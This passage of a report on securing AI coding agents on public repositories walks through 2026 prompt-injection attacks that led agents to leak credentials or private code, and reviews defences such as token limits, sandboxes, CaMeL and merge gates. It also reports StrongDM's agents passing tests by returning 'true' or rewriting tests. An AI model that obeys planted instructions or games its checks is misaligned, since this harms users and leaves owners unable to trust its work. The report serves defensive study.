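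Cline's fixes address both possibilities. It removed the triage agent, stopped using the cache in any workflow with publishing credentials, and replaced its permanent npm tokens with temporary ones that each release workflow requests when it runs.

### Four boundaries that failed in 2026

Security researchers published four other attacks on coding agents between April and August 2026. Each attack moved data or authority across a boundary that the project's owner had reason to rely on.

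| Disclosure | Boundary crossed | How the attack crossed it | State of the fix when published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control (April) | Between a job's secrets and the public page | The agent posted credentials on GitHub | Bounties paid, but no public advisories |
| Claude Code Action flaw (June) | Between strangers and users who may start the agent | A stranger's automated account passed the permission check | Fixed by version 1.0.94 |
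| GitLost (July) | Between an organization's private and public repositories | The agent read private files and answered in public | No code fix |
| Novee's findings (August) | Between one step or run and the next | A later step trusted what an earlier one had produced | Patches from Anthropic and Google |

### Secrets in a public comment

Attackers usually need their own server to receive stolen data, and a firewall can block the connection to it. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), by Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, describes attacks that use GitHub instead. The attacker writes instructions in a pull request's title, an issue or a comment, and the agent posts the stolen credentials on GitHub.

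SecurityWeek reports that the researchers used a pull request's title to attack Claude Code Security Review, which checks changes for vulnerabilities. The agent ran commands, collected credentials and reported them as a security finding or left them in the run's log. The researchers also used a series of issue comments to get the complete key for the paid model from Google's Gemini CLI Action, and they successfully attacked GitHub's Copilot agent.

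A firewall around the runner would not stop this attack, because an agent that answers users has to be able to post on GitHub. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* points out that GitHub limits the attack by usually withholding secrets from pull requests that come from forks. A complete outsider could therefore use a pull request's title only if the project had chosen a less protective trigger. This protection doesn't cover issues. Cline's triage job, for example, received the key for the Claude model whenever a stranger opened an issue.

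All three companies paid the researchers a reward. But Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that by mid-April none had published an advisory or an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. Guan told her he was certain that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Those users would have had no alert to upgrade.

### An automated account that passed as trusted

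By default, Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs only for users with write access to the repository. *Poisoning Claude Code*, by the security researcher RyotaK (2026), showed how a stranger could get around this rule. The Action exempted GitHub Apps, which are automated accounts that developers register on the platform, on the assumption that a repository's administrators had installed them. But anyone can register an App, and an App can open issues on public repositories where nobody has installed it. The Action therefore treated a stranger's App as a trusted user.

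One of the component's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person. The other mode, which runs automated tasks such as sorting issues, lacked that check.

RyotaK then examined the workflow that sorted issues in Anthropic's Claude Code repository. He wrote an issue that looked like an error message from a failed attempt to read an issue, with commands for trying again. Claude treated the error as real and ran the commands, which displayed the credentials in the runner's environment. Claude then wrote the credentials into the issue, using a tool it needed for its normal work.

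The stolen credentials gave the attacker more power than the triage job appeared to have. The attacker could use them to request a signed statement from GitHub identifying a program as a particular workflow in a particular repository. Anthropic's server would exchange that statement for a token that could change the repository's code and workflows. A similar workflow ran in the Claude Code Action's own repository, so the attacker could have altered the component that thousands of other workflows download.

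RyotaK found a longer route that didn't need an App. An example workflow published by Anthropic let any user start the agent, because an agent that sorts issues has to read strangers' issues. Anthropic's documentation called this setting risky and recommended it only for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as permission to label issues. But the permission needed for labeling also lets its holder edit other people's issues. The attack used this in two stages:

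1. The attacker's issue gets the triage agent to include its repository token in a summary of its work, which GitHub displays publicly.
2. The attacker waits for a maintainer to open an issue that mentions Claude, and uses the stolen token to change its text before the agent reads it. A second workflow accepts the issue because a trusted person opened it, and its agent gives away the credentials for the more powerful token.

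The permission check was based on who had opened the issue, but the agent acted on whatever the issue contained when the agent read it.

Anthropic fixed the App exception within four days of RyotaK's report on January 12. Fixing the example workflow took several rounds between February and April because he kept finding ways around the fixes. Anthropic turned off the public summary by default, made the component ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger, and removed credentials from the environment of the commands that Claude starts. It paid him $4,800 in total.

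RyotaK still advises against letting strangers start the agent, even in a workflow with no obvious way to send data out. By his own count, he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Anthropic may have fixed many of them, but that many reports is a good reason not to rely on the permission system alone.

### Private code in a public answer

In the GitLost attack, the attacker needed only the agent. The security company Noma tested GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which let a project describe an agent's task in ordinary language. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Instructions in a stranger's public issue led the agent to read a private repository and post the contents in a public comment.

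The agent used its own permissions to read the private repository and to comment. The attacker never obtained a credential or ran any code on the runner. Of the four disclosures, this is the clearest case of a confused deputy. Willison had described this attack in 2025 as an example of the lethal trifecta.

Outsiders normally can't assign issues, but a maintainer who assigns a plausible one still gives the agent the stranger's text.

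Accounts of GitLost disagree about who was at fault. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’: researchers tricked GitHub’s AI agent into leaking private repos* reports Noma's view that no change to the code can fix the flaw, and adds that GitHub had not documented it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames a misconfigured workflow. Both can be right. GitHub can't guarantee that a model will ignore every planted instruction, but an agent that answers public issues rarely needs access to private repositories, and without that access it can't leak them.

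The misconfiguration argument is weaker when an organization's public library shares code with a private product, because an agent might need to read both repositories to fix a bug properly. The owner would then have to choose between a less capable agent and one that could disclose the private code.

### When one run misleads the next

Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used in their own public repositories, and presented the results at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, 2026. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he argues that the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness combined decisions that each seemed safe, and that prompt injection was only the delivery mechanism. For example, one step approves a command because it only reads something, and another discloses a secret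 by publishing the output, as it does with all output.

According to Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026), a user without special permissions could run code on the machines behind Anthropic's and Google's repositories by opening an issue. On OpenAI's repository, the same technique instead hijacked the agent's next scheduled run.

The OpenAI attack worked because several stages of a workflow shared one folder. Codex's sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can change, protects a fixed list of files. An earlier stage could write to a file outside that list, and a later stage would then trust the file as part of its context. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes the result as persistent hijacking through writable workflow files.

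An AI maintainer is likely to face the same problem if its owner divides the work among several agents. Suppose one agent sorts issues and cannot change the code, while another merges patches and never sees a stranger's text directly. If the sorting agent leaves notes in a folder that the merging agent reads, a stranger can influence the merge through those notes. Cline's cache connected two jobs in a similar way, but the shared files contained code that the release job ran.

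Google's agent failed to enforce a restriction the repository's owner had set. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD* reports that a crafted settings file could run commands before the sandbox started. Google gave the flaw a severity score of 10 out of 10 and described its fix as an update to the trust model. The fix is in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub component.

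Anthropic patched its workflow several times. Meged says each patch closed the hole he had reported but also showed him the new boundary, so he knew where to look next. SC Media reports that one of his later attacks encoded stolen data in requests to an attacker-controlled repository on Hugging Face. That site was pre-approved in Claude Code. PointGuard AI lists Claude Code versions before 2.1.163 as affected.

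Meged praises Anthropic's individual fixes and its payments, but thinks that paying for one bypass at a time encourages a company to consider the matter closed without changing the underlying design. RyotaK's repeated rounds with Anthropic support this view, and Meged adds that the attacks became harder to detect with each round. But a redesign would take longer than a patch, and leaving known holes open in the meantime would keep users exposed.

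His claim that prompt injection was merely the delivery mechanism is slightly overstated, because a model that ignored every planted instruction would have stopped the attacks that began with text in an issue. But no current model is that reliable, and some of the weaknesses don't depend on a model. Cline's release job, for example, would have loaded altered files from the cache no matter which program had put them there.

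### Demonstrations and actual harm

Of these five cases, only Cline's is known to have led to an unauthorized release to users. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, lists it as an incident. Users received software they had not asked for, but Cline found no sign that anyone had taken their data. The damage was small because the intruder chose a harmless program. The same script could have installed malware, and no control at Cline would have prevented that.

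The other four were demonstrations by security researchers, though some came closer to real attacks than others. Khan tested the first step against Cline on a copy, whereas Meged obtained secrets from Anthropic's live workflow. RyotaK published a picture of a test commit he made using the flaw he found, but he didn't alter the component that other projects use. He says attackers had exploited variants of the misconfiguration before his article appeared, but the only example in his timeline is Cline, where the intruder's route remains unproven.

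The small number of known victims is weak evidence that such thefts are rare. Meged's last method for taking secrets from Anthropic's workflow left no logs and made no connection to an attacker's server. Cline learned that its npm token was still active only when someone published with it. The repository's history showed nothing wrong, so Cline had to check two months of releases across four distribution channels and compare the npm packages file by file with the source code to find out whether the intruder had released anything else.

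## Access controls that limit what a deceived agent can do

Access controls can limit the damage from an attack even if the model is no harder to deceive. An access control is a rule about which actions a program can carry out, enforced by software outside the model. For example, an agent can't publish releases with a token that lacks permission to do so. An instruction in CLAUDE.md not to publish isn't an access control, because the model might ignore it or an attacker might override it. Access controls are guided by the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs.

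A harness can block the model from using any tool that isn't on an approved list, but the list doesn't restrict the programs that an approved tool starts. Even if an agent may only run the project's tests, a test added by a stranger's pull request can start any program on the runner. A read-only token would still restrict that test, because GitHub checks a token's permissions regardless of which program uses it.

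### Permissions that a stranger could use

The argument for strict access controls runs as follows:

1. The agent reads text that strangers wrote.
2. It cannot reliably refuse instructions in that text.
3. A stranger whose instruction it follows can use any permission the agent has.
4. The owner should therefore give the agent only permissions that they could tolerate a stranger using.

The first premise is true of any AI maintainer on a public project. The third holds because the platform receives a valid token, which does not show who originated the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorized.

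People dispute the second premise because newer models resist prompt injection much better. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused both instruction-file attacks in the GitInject experiments on live GitHub workflows. But an attacker can try many times and needs only one success. Isbarov and colleagues could not tell whether capability, training or the system prompt had made those two models resistant, and they concluded that owners can't assume the next release will fix the vulnerability. Resistance to injection also doesn't protect against deceptive bug reports.

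The objection has some merit for minor permissions. An owner might reasonably let a model that resists deception label issues, since a wrong label does little harm. A publishing token is different because one successful attack could harm every user of the library, and withholding the token would hardly limit an agent that only fixes bugs.

If an agent should have only the permissions its owner would give a stranger, it cannot be a maintainer, because no sensible owner would let a stranger merge code. An owner who still wants code merged without human review can give the merge permission not to the agent but to an ordinary program that merges only under fixed conditions.

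### The step that each control blocks

Most attacks need several steps, such as starting the agent, finding a credential and sending it out. Each control in the table blocks one kind of step.

| Control | Step it blocks | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only repository token | The agent uses the token to push code or post a comment | Read whatever the token can read, or use another credential on the runner |
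| Restricted tools | The agent runs a command that finds or sends a credential | Misuse the remaining tools, or mislead a code review |
| Sandbox | A command reaches files or programs outside a closed-off area | Use anything inside that area |
| Network limits | The runner sends data to an attacker's server or downloads a script from it | Use a permitted site, including GitHub |
| Instruction files loaded only from the main branch | The harness treats a stranger's file as the owner's guidance | Put the same words in an issue, or get the file merged |
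| Author filter | A stranger starts the agent | Wait until a trusted person starts it on the stranger's text |
| Separate build caches | Files from the agent's job reach the release job | Change the source code that the release job builds |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | The attacker uses a stolen credential days later | Use it at once, or run code inside the release job |
| Branch rules | The agent pushes to the main branch or approves its own change | Deceive whoever gives the approval |

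Sandboxes and network limits stopped some attacks in GitInject, but a sandbox protects a credential only if it blocks access to every copy. One sandbox hid the repository's token from the commands the agent started, so an attempt to print it failed. Network limits blocked an attempt to send data to an outside server. But the same token was also in a file written by GitHub's standard download step, and Codex's sandbox let commands read that file. GPT-4o mini followed an instruction in a pull request's text and posted the token in a comment.

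Network limits have a similar weakness because the agent needs some connections for its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injected prompt can still leak private data by having the agent write a plausible message. An AI maintainer that is allowed to comment on issues could leak data through its comments in the same way.

Restricting an agent's tools may delay an attack without preventing it, because the agent can still write a malicious command into a source file for the tests to run later.

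Author filters check who started the agent. The router software project OpenWrt has a workflow, *Claude Code Review*, that starts only when an owner, member or collaborator comments with a certain command. Its token's listed permissions include reading code and writing to pull requests, but not writing code. The vulnerability database OSV lists a flaw in Anthropic's component that an author filter would not have stopped. A hostile pull request could expose a workflow's secrets once a privileged user, or an automatic trigger, ran Claude on it.

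Anthropic's component can now restore a project's configuration from the branch that a pull request would change, so the model need not receive a stranger's version of CLAUDE.md as the owner's instructions. Isbarov and colleagues would have to repeat their attacks to measure how much this helps.

Branch rules make the platform refuse a change until it meets the requirements for merging. Approval must come from an account the agent can't use, so that the agent can't approve its own patch. The agent must also be unable to change the rules. GitHub's *Security Architecture* documentation for Agentic Workflows shows a configuration that blocks the tools for deleting a repository and changing branch protection.

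### Nine attacks and five ordinary tasks

Isbarov and colleagues tested some of these controls against nine attacks delivered through pull requests. They also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks: finding a vulnerability, noticing missing tests, recognizing a false alarm about secrets, verifying a security fix and spotting outdated documentation. They ran each attack and task five times under each set of controls.

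| Controls | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Honest tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| No stored repository token | 6 | 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed before the agent runs | 3 | 4 |
| Author filter | 0 | 4 |
| Permission to advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| No stored token, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
| Those three controls plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |

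The table shows which attacks still succeed against the defenses. Its two successes out of nine don't mean that 22% of real attacks would get through, because the nine were selected from attacks that work without defenses.

Removing the stored token didn't impair the review tasks because they didn't use it. GitHub's download step normally leaves the token on the runner so that later git commands can log in. A reviewing agent already has the files and posts its comments by another route, so the stored copy only helps an attacker. A single setting removes it, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend that setting for every project that uses the download step, even those without an AI agent. An AI maintainer that writes fixes would need a replacement credential to push them with git, unless a separate job did the pushing.

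The setting stopped the three attacks on the token but didn't protect the key for the Gemini model, which was in the memory of the program that had started the agent's commands. Restricting the tools stopped those attacks and the theft of the key, but it also prevented the one legitimate task that needed a command line. This restriction would hinder an AI maintainer more, because it usually has to run code to test a repair.

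Four of the nine attacks made a review overlook a planted flaw. Restricting tools stopped none of these four. Removing Markdown files stopped the three that used an instruction file, but it also removed legitimate documentation and would miss instructions in other file types that agents load. Loading instruction files only from the main branch would preserve that documentation, but Isbarov and colleagues did not measure this defense.

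Two attacks remained possible after the team combined the three cheaper controls. One used a very long pull request to run up the owner's bill, a cost that a limit on input size would reduce. The other used the pull request's text to make the reviewer approve a flaw. In separate tests of individual models, the second attack failed on the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Combining a resistant model with a few cheap controls can therefore stop attacks that would get past either one alone.

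All nine attacks came from people outside the trusted list, so the author filter kept the agent from starting and none succeeded. An honest contributor outside the list would have received no review either. Isbarov and colleagues attribute the zero success rate to their set of attacks rather than to the defense, because the set included no instruction file that the project had already merged. The filter is also more limiting for an AI maintainer than the table suggests, because reading strangers' bug reports is a large part of its job.

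Removing the agent's permission to merge stopped it from merging anything by itself. The table shows no benefit because the attacks still achieved their original goals, such as a misleading review or a leaked token. For a project worried mainly about its released code, blocking those merges is a substantial gain, but the project then needs another way to decide what to merge.

### Meta's Rule of Two

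Removing permissions one at a time can leave a dangerous combination in place. Meta's Agents Rule of Two addresses this by barring an agent from working unsupervised if, within one session, it processes untrustworthy inputs, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change state or communicate externally. A session is one continuous context, the text that the model has received so far.

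Meta gives the example of a software development agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal systems. Because the agent can reach and change sensitive systems, the company must keep untrustworthy inputs away from it. Meta suggests filtering all data by author. A public project that copied this design would have to keep its agent from reading issues filed by strangers.

The alternative for a public project is to let the agent read strangers' text and change state, but deny it access to sensitive systems and private data. Whether an AI maintainer can work this way depends on what counts as a sensitive system. Even if its runner holds no secrets, the agent can still change a library that thousands of programs download. If the main branch is a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties and Meta's rule forbids it to work unsupervised. If only private data counts, the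 rule permits it, which is the gap Willison objected to. The first reading fits Meta's text better, because Meta's example of an agent without access to sensitive systems runs in a test environment, where a successful injection has no meaningful effect.

Meta also lets an agent change its combination partway through. For example, it could browse the internet, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A project might use one session to read a stranger's issue and another to merge the fix. This helps only if the first session's notes don't carry the stranger's words into the second. A label from a fixed list is much safer to pass on than a free-text summary.

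### How CaMeL keeps data out of the plan

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models, one to plan and the other to read. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

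1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and fetches the messages.
3. The reading model extracts an address from them. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in a message can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it.
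5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tags against the owner's policy and allows or refuses the action.

An attacker who writes in the channel can still make the reading model return the wrong address. Step 5 covers this case, because a policy can block messages to an address that came from an untrusted source. That policy would also block messages to Bob's real address, which came from the same channel, so the owner would have to let the agent check addresses against a trusted directory.

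*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, while agents complete about as many tasks as they do without it. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 security tests in four simulated settings, but it wasn't designed for agents that work on code repositories. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well CaMeL would protect an AI maintainer or how many bugs the agent could still fix.

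*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that tagging data fails to protect some plans if the tags ignore the plan's branches. For example, a plan might close an issue if the reading model classifies it as spam and otherwise mark it as urgent. Neither action contains any of the stranger's text, yet that text determines which one happens. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to track this influence too. Even a refused action can leak private information if an attacker sees the details of the request, though seeing only which tool the interpreter refused is harmless. A public project that publishes its agent's logs would therefore need to keep those details out of them.

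CaMeL's policies also check one action at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so an owner could require tests to run before every merge. The checker simplifies loops, so it will reject some safe plans.

CaMeL suits an AI maintainer poorly for two reasons. It is designed for requests from trusted users, but an AI maintainer takes repair requests from strangers' issues. A useful patch also depends on what the issue says, so CaMeL would tag its code as untrusted. A policy against merging untrusted code would block nearly every fix, while a policy that allowed it would let through patches prompted by deceptive bug reports. CaMeL could still protect the actions around the patch, for instance by preventing a stranger's text from determining which repository the agent reads or where it sends a message.

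### Restricted outputs in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows let an agent propose changes without permission to make them, a mechanism that GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) calls safe outputs. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off part of the runner, with read-only access to the repository and no secrets. A separate proxy program holds the key for the paid model and forwards the agent's requests to it. To open a pull request or post a comment, the agent submits a request, which the harness saves as a file.

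After the agent stops, other programs check whether the owner allowed the kind of action requested in the file and whether the agent stayed within a limit, such as three pull requests per run. They also remove secrets and unwanted links. A second AI agent with no write permission then looks for leaked secrets and malicious patches. If it approves, another job carries out the request, using a token with only the permissions needed for that kind of action.

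This prevents a deceived agent from pushing code directly or giving away the repository's token, but it doesn't fully protect the owner from unauthorized model charges. According to GitHub's documentation, the proxy can't reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the container. A malicious dependency might therefore use the paid model through the proxy even though it can't see the key.

According to InfoQ, the GitLost attack needed only the agent's existing permissions to access private repositories and post comments. A filter that removes tokens may not flag ordinary source code as secret, and one comment is enough to leak it.

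GitHub also offers controls on what the agent reads. In GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, a filter removes content by untrusted authors before the run starts. This works like an author filter and has the same drawback. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a finer-grained system that labels each piece of data by secrecy and trustworthiness. An agent can read a private repository only if the agent's label includes that repository. If the system also checked these labels before each comment, it could stop GitLost without banning comments.

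The write jobs in GitHub's diagram create issues, comments, pull requests and labels, but none merges code. The design therefore leaves merging to a person or another program. A project that automatically merges every pull request the agent opens restores much of the access that this design withholds from the agent.

### What the platforms permit by default

Owners often keep default settings, so the defaults matter as much as the available controls. GitHub (2023) made the workflow token read-only by default for new organizations but left existing ones unchanged, so an older project may still give every workflow permission to write code. According to its documentation, GitHub limits the token to reading when a pull request comes from a public fork. A workflow can also override a permissive default by listing the permissions it needs, and GitHub then withdraws all the others except access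 to basic information about the repository.

The table's entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline are based on the workflow examples that Isbarov and colleagues recorded in 2026. The Agentic Workflows row is based on GitHub's summary of the default security model and on GitHub's *Security Best Practices*.

| Product or example | Protection by default | Exposure by default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | No secrets, read-only tools, approved websites only, pull requests from forks blocked | Steps and connections that the owner adds need their own security review |
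| Anthropic: reviewing pull requests | A short list of tools for reading and commenting | The repository token stays on the runner |
| Anthropic: sorting issues | None recorded | Any user can start the agent, its tools are unrestricted, and the token stays on the runner |
| OpenAI: reviewing pull requests | Codex's standard sandbox | The token stays where sandboxed commands can read it |
| Google: general assistant | No stored token, and only five commands for reading or printing text | Those commands can still search the runner's files |
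| Cline: answering comments | None recorded | Anyone who mentions Cline in a comment can start it, and its tools are unrestricted |

Anthropic's documentation is stricter than its example for sorting issues. A November 2025 version of the page *Security* states that only users with write access can start the component and that automated accounts can't do so by default. It calls the setting that lets other users start the component a significant security risk. But in January 2026, RyotaK found that one of the component's modes let any automated account start it. An owner who relies on a documented default should therefore test it with an outside account.

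### A triage-and-fix workflow in separate jobs

Suppose the library that reads configuration files has a single job where an agent sorts issues, writes fixes, runs the tests and merges the result. The job holds the key for the model and a token that can write code. The release workflow later loads dependencies from the shared cache. An owner could split this work into seven jobs, each on a fresh runner.

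| Job | What it does | Repository permissions | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | An agent reads the issue, chooses a label from a fixed list and answers yes or no to attempting a fix | Read issues | The model, through a proxy. No command line |
| Label | A program applies the label if it is on the list | Write issues | None |
| Fix | An agent reads the issue and the code, tries out a repair and saves it as a patch | Read issues and code | The model, through a proxy, and a server with approved packages |
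| Test | A program applies the patch and runs the tests | Read code | The server with approved packages |
| Merge | A program checks which files the patch changes, opens a pull request and merges the exact patch that passed | Write code and pull requests | None. It runs no code from the project |
| Build | A program builds the new version from the main branch without using the shared cache | Read code | The server with approved packages |
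| Publish | A program uploads the finished package | None | A publishing credential that expires within minutes. It runs no code from the project |

The merge job's token can change much more code than a single patch does. The job therefore contains no agent and never runs the project's code, so neither a stranger's text nor a malicious test gives an attacker direct access to that token. The job also rejects any patch that changes a file on the owner's protected list, which covers workflow definitions, instruction files, the agent's settings and the lock file. Branch rules allow only this job to change the main branch, and no job can change those rules.

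Several attacks from earlier sections would now fail partway through. An issue title like the one in the Cline attack could still contain an instruction to install a package, but the sorting agent has no command line to run it. If the fixing agent installed the package, the package's script would have no repository or publishing token to steal. The script might still fill the shared cache with altered files, but the build job wouldn't use them. The merge job would block any edit to CLAUDE.md. GitLost would also fail, because each token covers only this repository and the agents can't post comments.

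Separating building from publishing matters because a build runs code from the project's dependencies. In Cline's release workflow, that code ran in the same job that held the publishing tokens. With separate jobs, a malicious dependency could still alter the package during the build, but it couldn't steal the credential and publish more versions later.

The redesign makes the agent less useful. It can't ask a user for more details, though the owner could add a job that posts one of several fixed questions. Someone else must handle dependency updates, because they change the lock file. The tests also run twice for most fixes, once while the agent works and once on the clean runner. These drawbacks are modest for a project that releases software to many users, but they may be too much for a hobby project with no users.

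A stranger can still influence the sorting agent's answers. At worst, the issue gets the wrong label or the project pays for an unnecessary repair attempt. A daily limit on runs would cap that expense. The fixing agent's output is much harder to restrict because a patch can contain any code.

### A harmful patch that breaks no rule

If the web application used the same seven jobs, the sorting agent might reasonably approve the attacker's request to stop locking accounts after ten wrong passwords. The fixing agent would then delete the limit and save the patch. If no test covered the limit, the tests would pass, and the merge job would accept the patch as a change to an ordinary source file. The publishing job would deliver the weakened login to users, even though no agent had exceeded its permissions and no credential had leaked.

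The owner could add the login code to the list of protected files, which would stop that patch. Protecting code that checks passwords or encrypts data makes sense, but attackers don't always need to change those files. SWExploit hid its vulnerabilities in whichever function received text from outside. In the configuration library, that could be the function that reads a file, and protecting it would prevent the agent from fixing the crash on empty files.

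An agent needs the same permission to repair a function as to plant a flaw in it, so a repository owner who lets an agent write code has to judge each patch by what the code does.

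## Tests, scanners and AI reviewers as a substitute for people

A project without human review can run tests on a patch, scan it for known types of flaws, or have a second AI model read it. StrongDM, the company whose team banned human code review, has published the fullest argument that automated checks can be enough.

### StrongDM's case for dropping review

StrongDM sells software that controls who can access a company's systems. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes how he and two colleagues there have worked since July 2025 under rules that forbid people to write or review code. People write specifications, and agents write code and revise it until it behaves as specified.

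The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true", which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. An agent can also rewrite a test stored in the same repository as the code. The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish. It often keeps these outside the codebase so that the agents can't see them.

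Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents of its own, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. Instead of a single pass or fail, the team measures what it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed across the scenarios

The team uses language models to judge the runs. It also had agents build working imitations of the outside services its product connects to, including Okta, Slack and Google Drive. The imitations let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be too dangerous to cause in the real services.

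There are good reasons to work this way. People can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that the time spent reviewing each pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Running a scenario also shows what the code does, which someone reading it would have to predict. And a team can rerun a good scenario on every later patch with little extra effort, whereas a person has to start again each time.

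Willison compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but works well. The product was security software, the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. He also doubted the economics. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month, more than most volunteer projects could pay.

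Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025, but neither he nor McCarthy gives a satisfaction score, a defect count or the result of an outside security test. Their accounts show that a small team can build software this way, but not how secure it is. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so the coding and testing agents may miss the same fault. By August 2026, Osmani was advising teams that build such systems to keep reviewing code, but to choose where review is needed most (*Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*).

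StrongDM says that people define what the system should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter. Its method also depends on those definitions, but an AI maintainer on a public project takes some of them from issues written by strangers.

### Two questions about a patch

A merge gate has to check that the software now does what the reporter asked for and that it does nothing else the owner would reject.

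Tests and scenarios answer the first question for the cases they cover. They give little evidence on the second, because a program can do any number of other things. Suppose the agent fixes the configuration library's crash on empty files and also adds a helper like SWExploit's, which runs commands only when a file starts with a secret phrase. Every test would pass, and satisfaction could reach 100%. More runs wouldn't help much, because satisfaction is an average over typical use and an attacker picks the one input that causes harm.

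The web application that locks accounts after ten wrong passwords is a harder case. The attacker files an issue asking to remove the limit, and the patch removes it and adds nothing, so it matches the issue exactly. The second question exposes the problem only if the gate compares the patch with what the owner wants, which includes preventing unlimited password guesses.

Owners can turn some of their security requirements into tests, such as one in which an outsider tries a thousand passwords and must not get in. The agent must not be able to edit these tests, or an attacker could ask it to change them along with the code. The tests cover only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought of.

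Tools can also check directly for behavior that no one requested. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, a tool that checks for backdoors by comparing a program before and after a change. One sign it looks for is suspicious system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system. On legitimate changes to programs such as PHP and ProFTPD, Lily raised a false alarm in 0.2% of 8,640 runs on single commits and 4.3% of 1,000 runs on whole releases. Those rates would be low enough for an unattended project. But deleting a login limit might not cause any unusual system calls, so this kind of check could miss it.

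### SWEADV: repairs that pass the tests and plant a flaw

Trad and colleagues built the benchmark SWEADV from 150 real bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repair tasks for Python projects. They made five deceptive versions of each bug report, 750 in all. Each version kept the real bug and added a requirement that would introduce one of five vulnerabilities: running an attacker's commands, loading untrusted data unsafely, writing files to the wrong place, exhausting the machine's resources, or hashing sensitive values weakly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reports, and a trial agent attempted each repair. The researchers kept a report only if the trial agent introduced the flaw and connected it to the repaired code, a test that a real attacker could also run.

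They then ran an agent on the reports with each of three other models. An attack counted as successful if the patch passed the tests and the repaired code called the planted flaw. This happened in 52.5% of attempts with GPT-5-Mini, 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.5% with DeepSeek-R, an average of 51.7%.

The test results did not reveal the attacks. MiniMax-M2.5 passed the tests on 76.0% of the original reports and 72.9% of the deceptive ones. GPT-5-Mini passed on more of the deceptive reports (63.5%) than the original ones (55.3%), perhaps because the deceptive reports contained more detailed instructions.

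The average may overstate the immediate danger. The planted code takes its input from an environment variable, which many attackers could not change. The three models were also not the strongest available, although most of the reports that fooled all three also fooled Claude Opus 4.5.

Trad and colleagues tested four ways of detecting the attacks and reported accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right. The last two columns are estimates calculated from their published scores.

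| Check | What it examines | Average accuracy | Attacks caught | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue screening by an AI model | The issue | 62.3% | About 55% | About 2% |
| Static analysis (Semgrep and Bandit) | The patch | 39.4% | About 24% | Under 1% |
| AI patch review | The patch and the scanners' findings | 55.4% | About 45% | About 5% |
| Combination | The issue, the patch and the scanners' findings | 65.9% | About 58% | About 2% |

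Accuracy is misleading here because most of the test cases were attacks. If the issue set contained all 750 deceptive reports and the 150 originals, a filter that flagged everything would have been 83% accurate. The F1 score, which Trad and colleagues also report, makes it possible to work out how many attacks a check caught:

F1 = 2 × attacks caught ÷ (2 × attacks caught + attacks missed + false alarms)

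Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, screened issues with 66.0% accuracy and an F1 score of 74.5%. On 900 issues, those figures correspond to 306 errors, with about 447 attacks caught, 303 missed and 3 false alarms. The estimates for patches assume that the set consisted of the successful attacks and the honest repairs that passed the tests. Calculations under that assumption match the catch rates that Trad and colleagues report for the two scanners.

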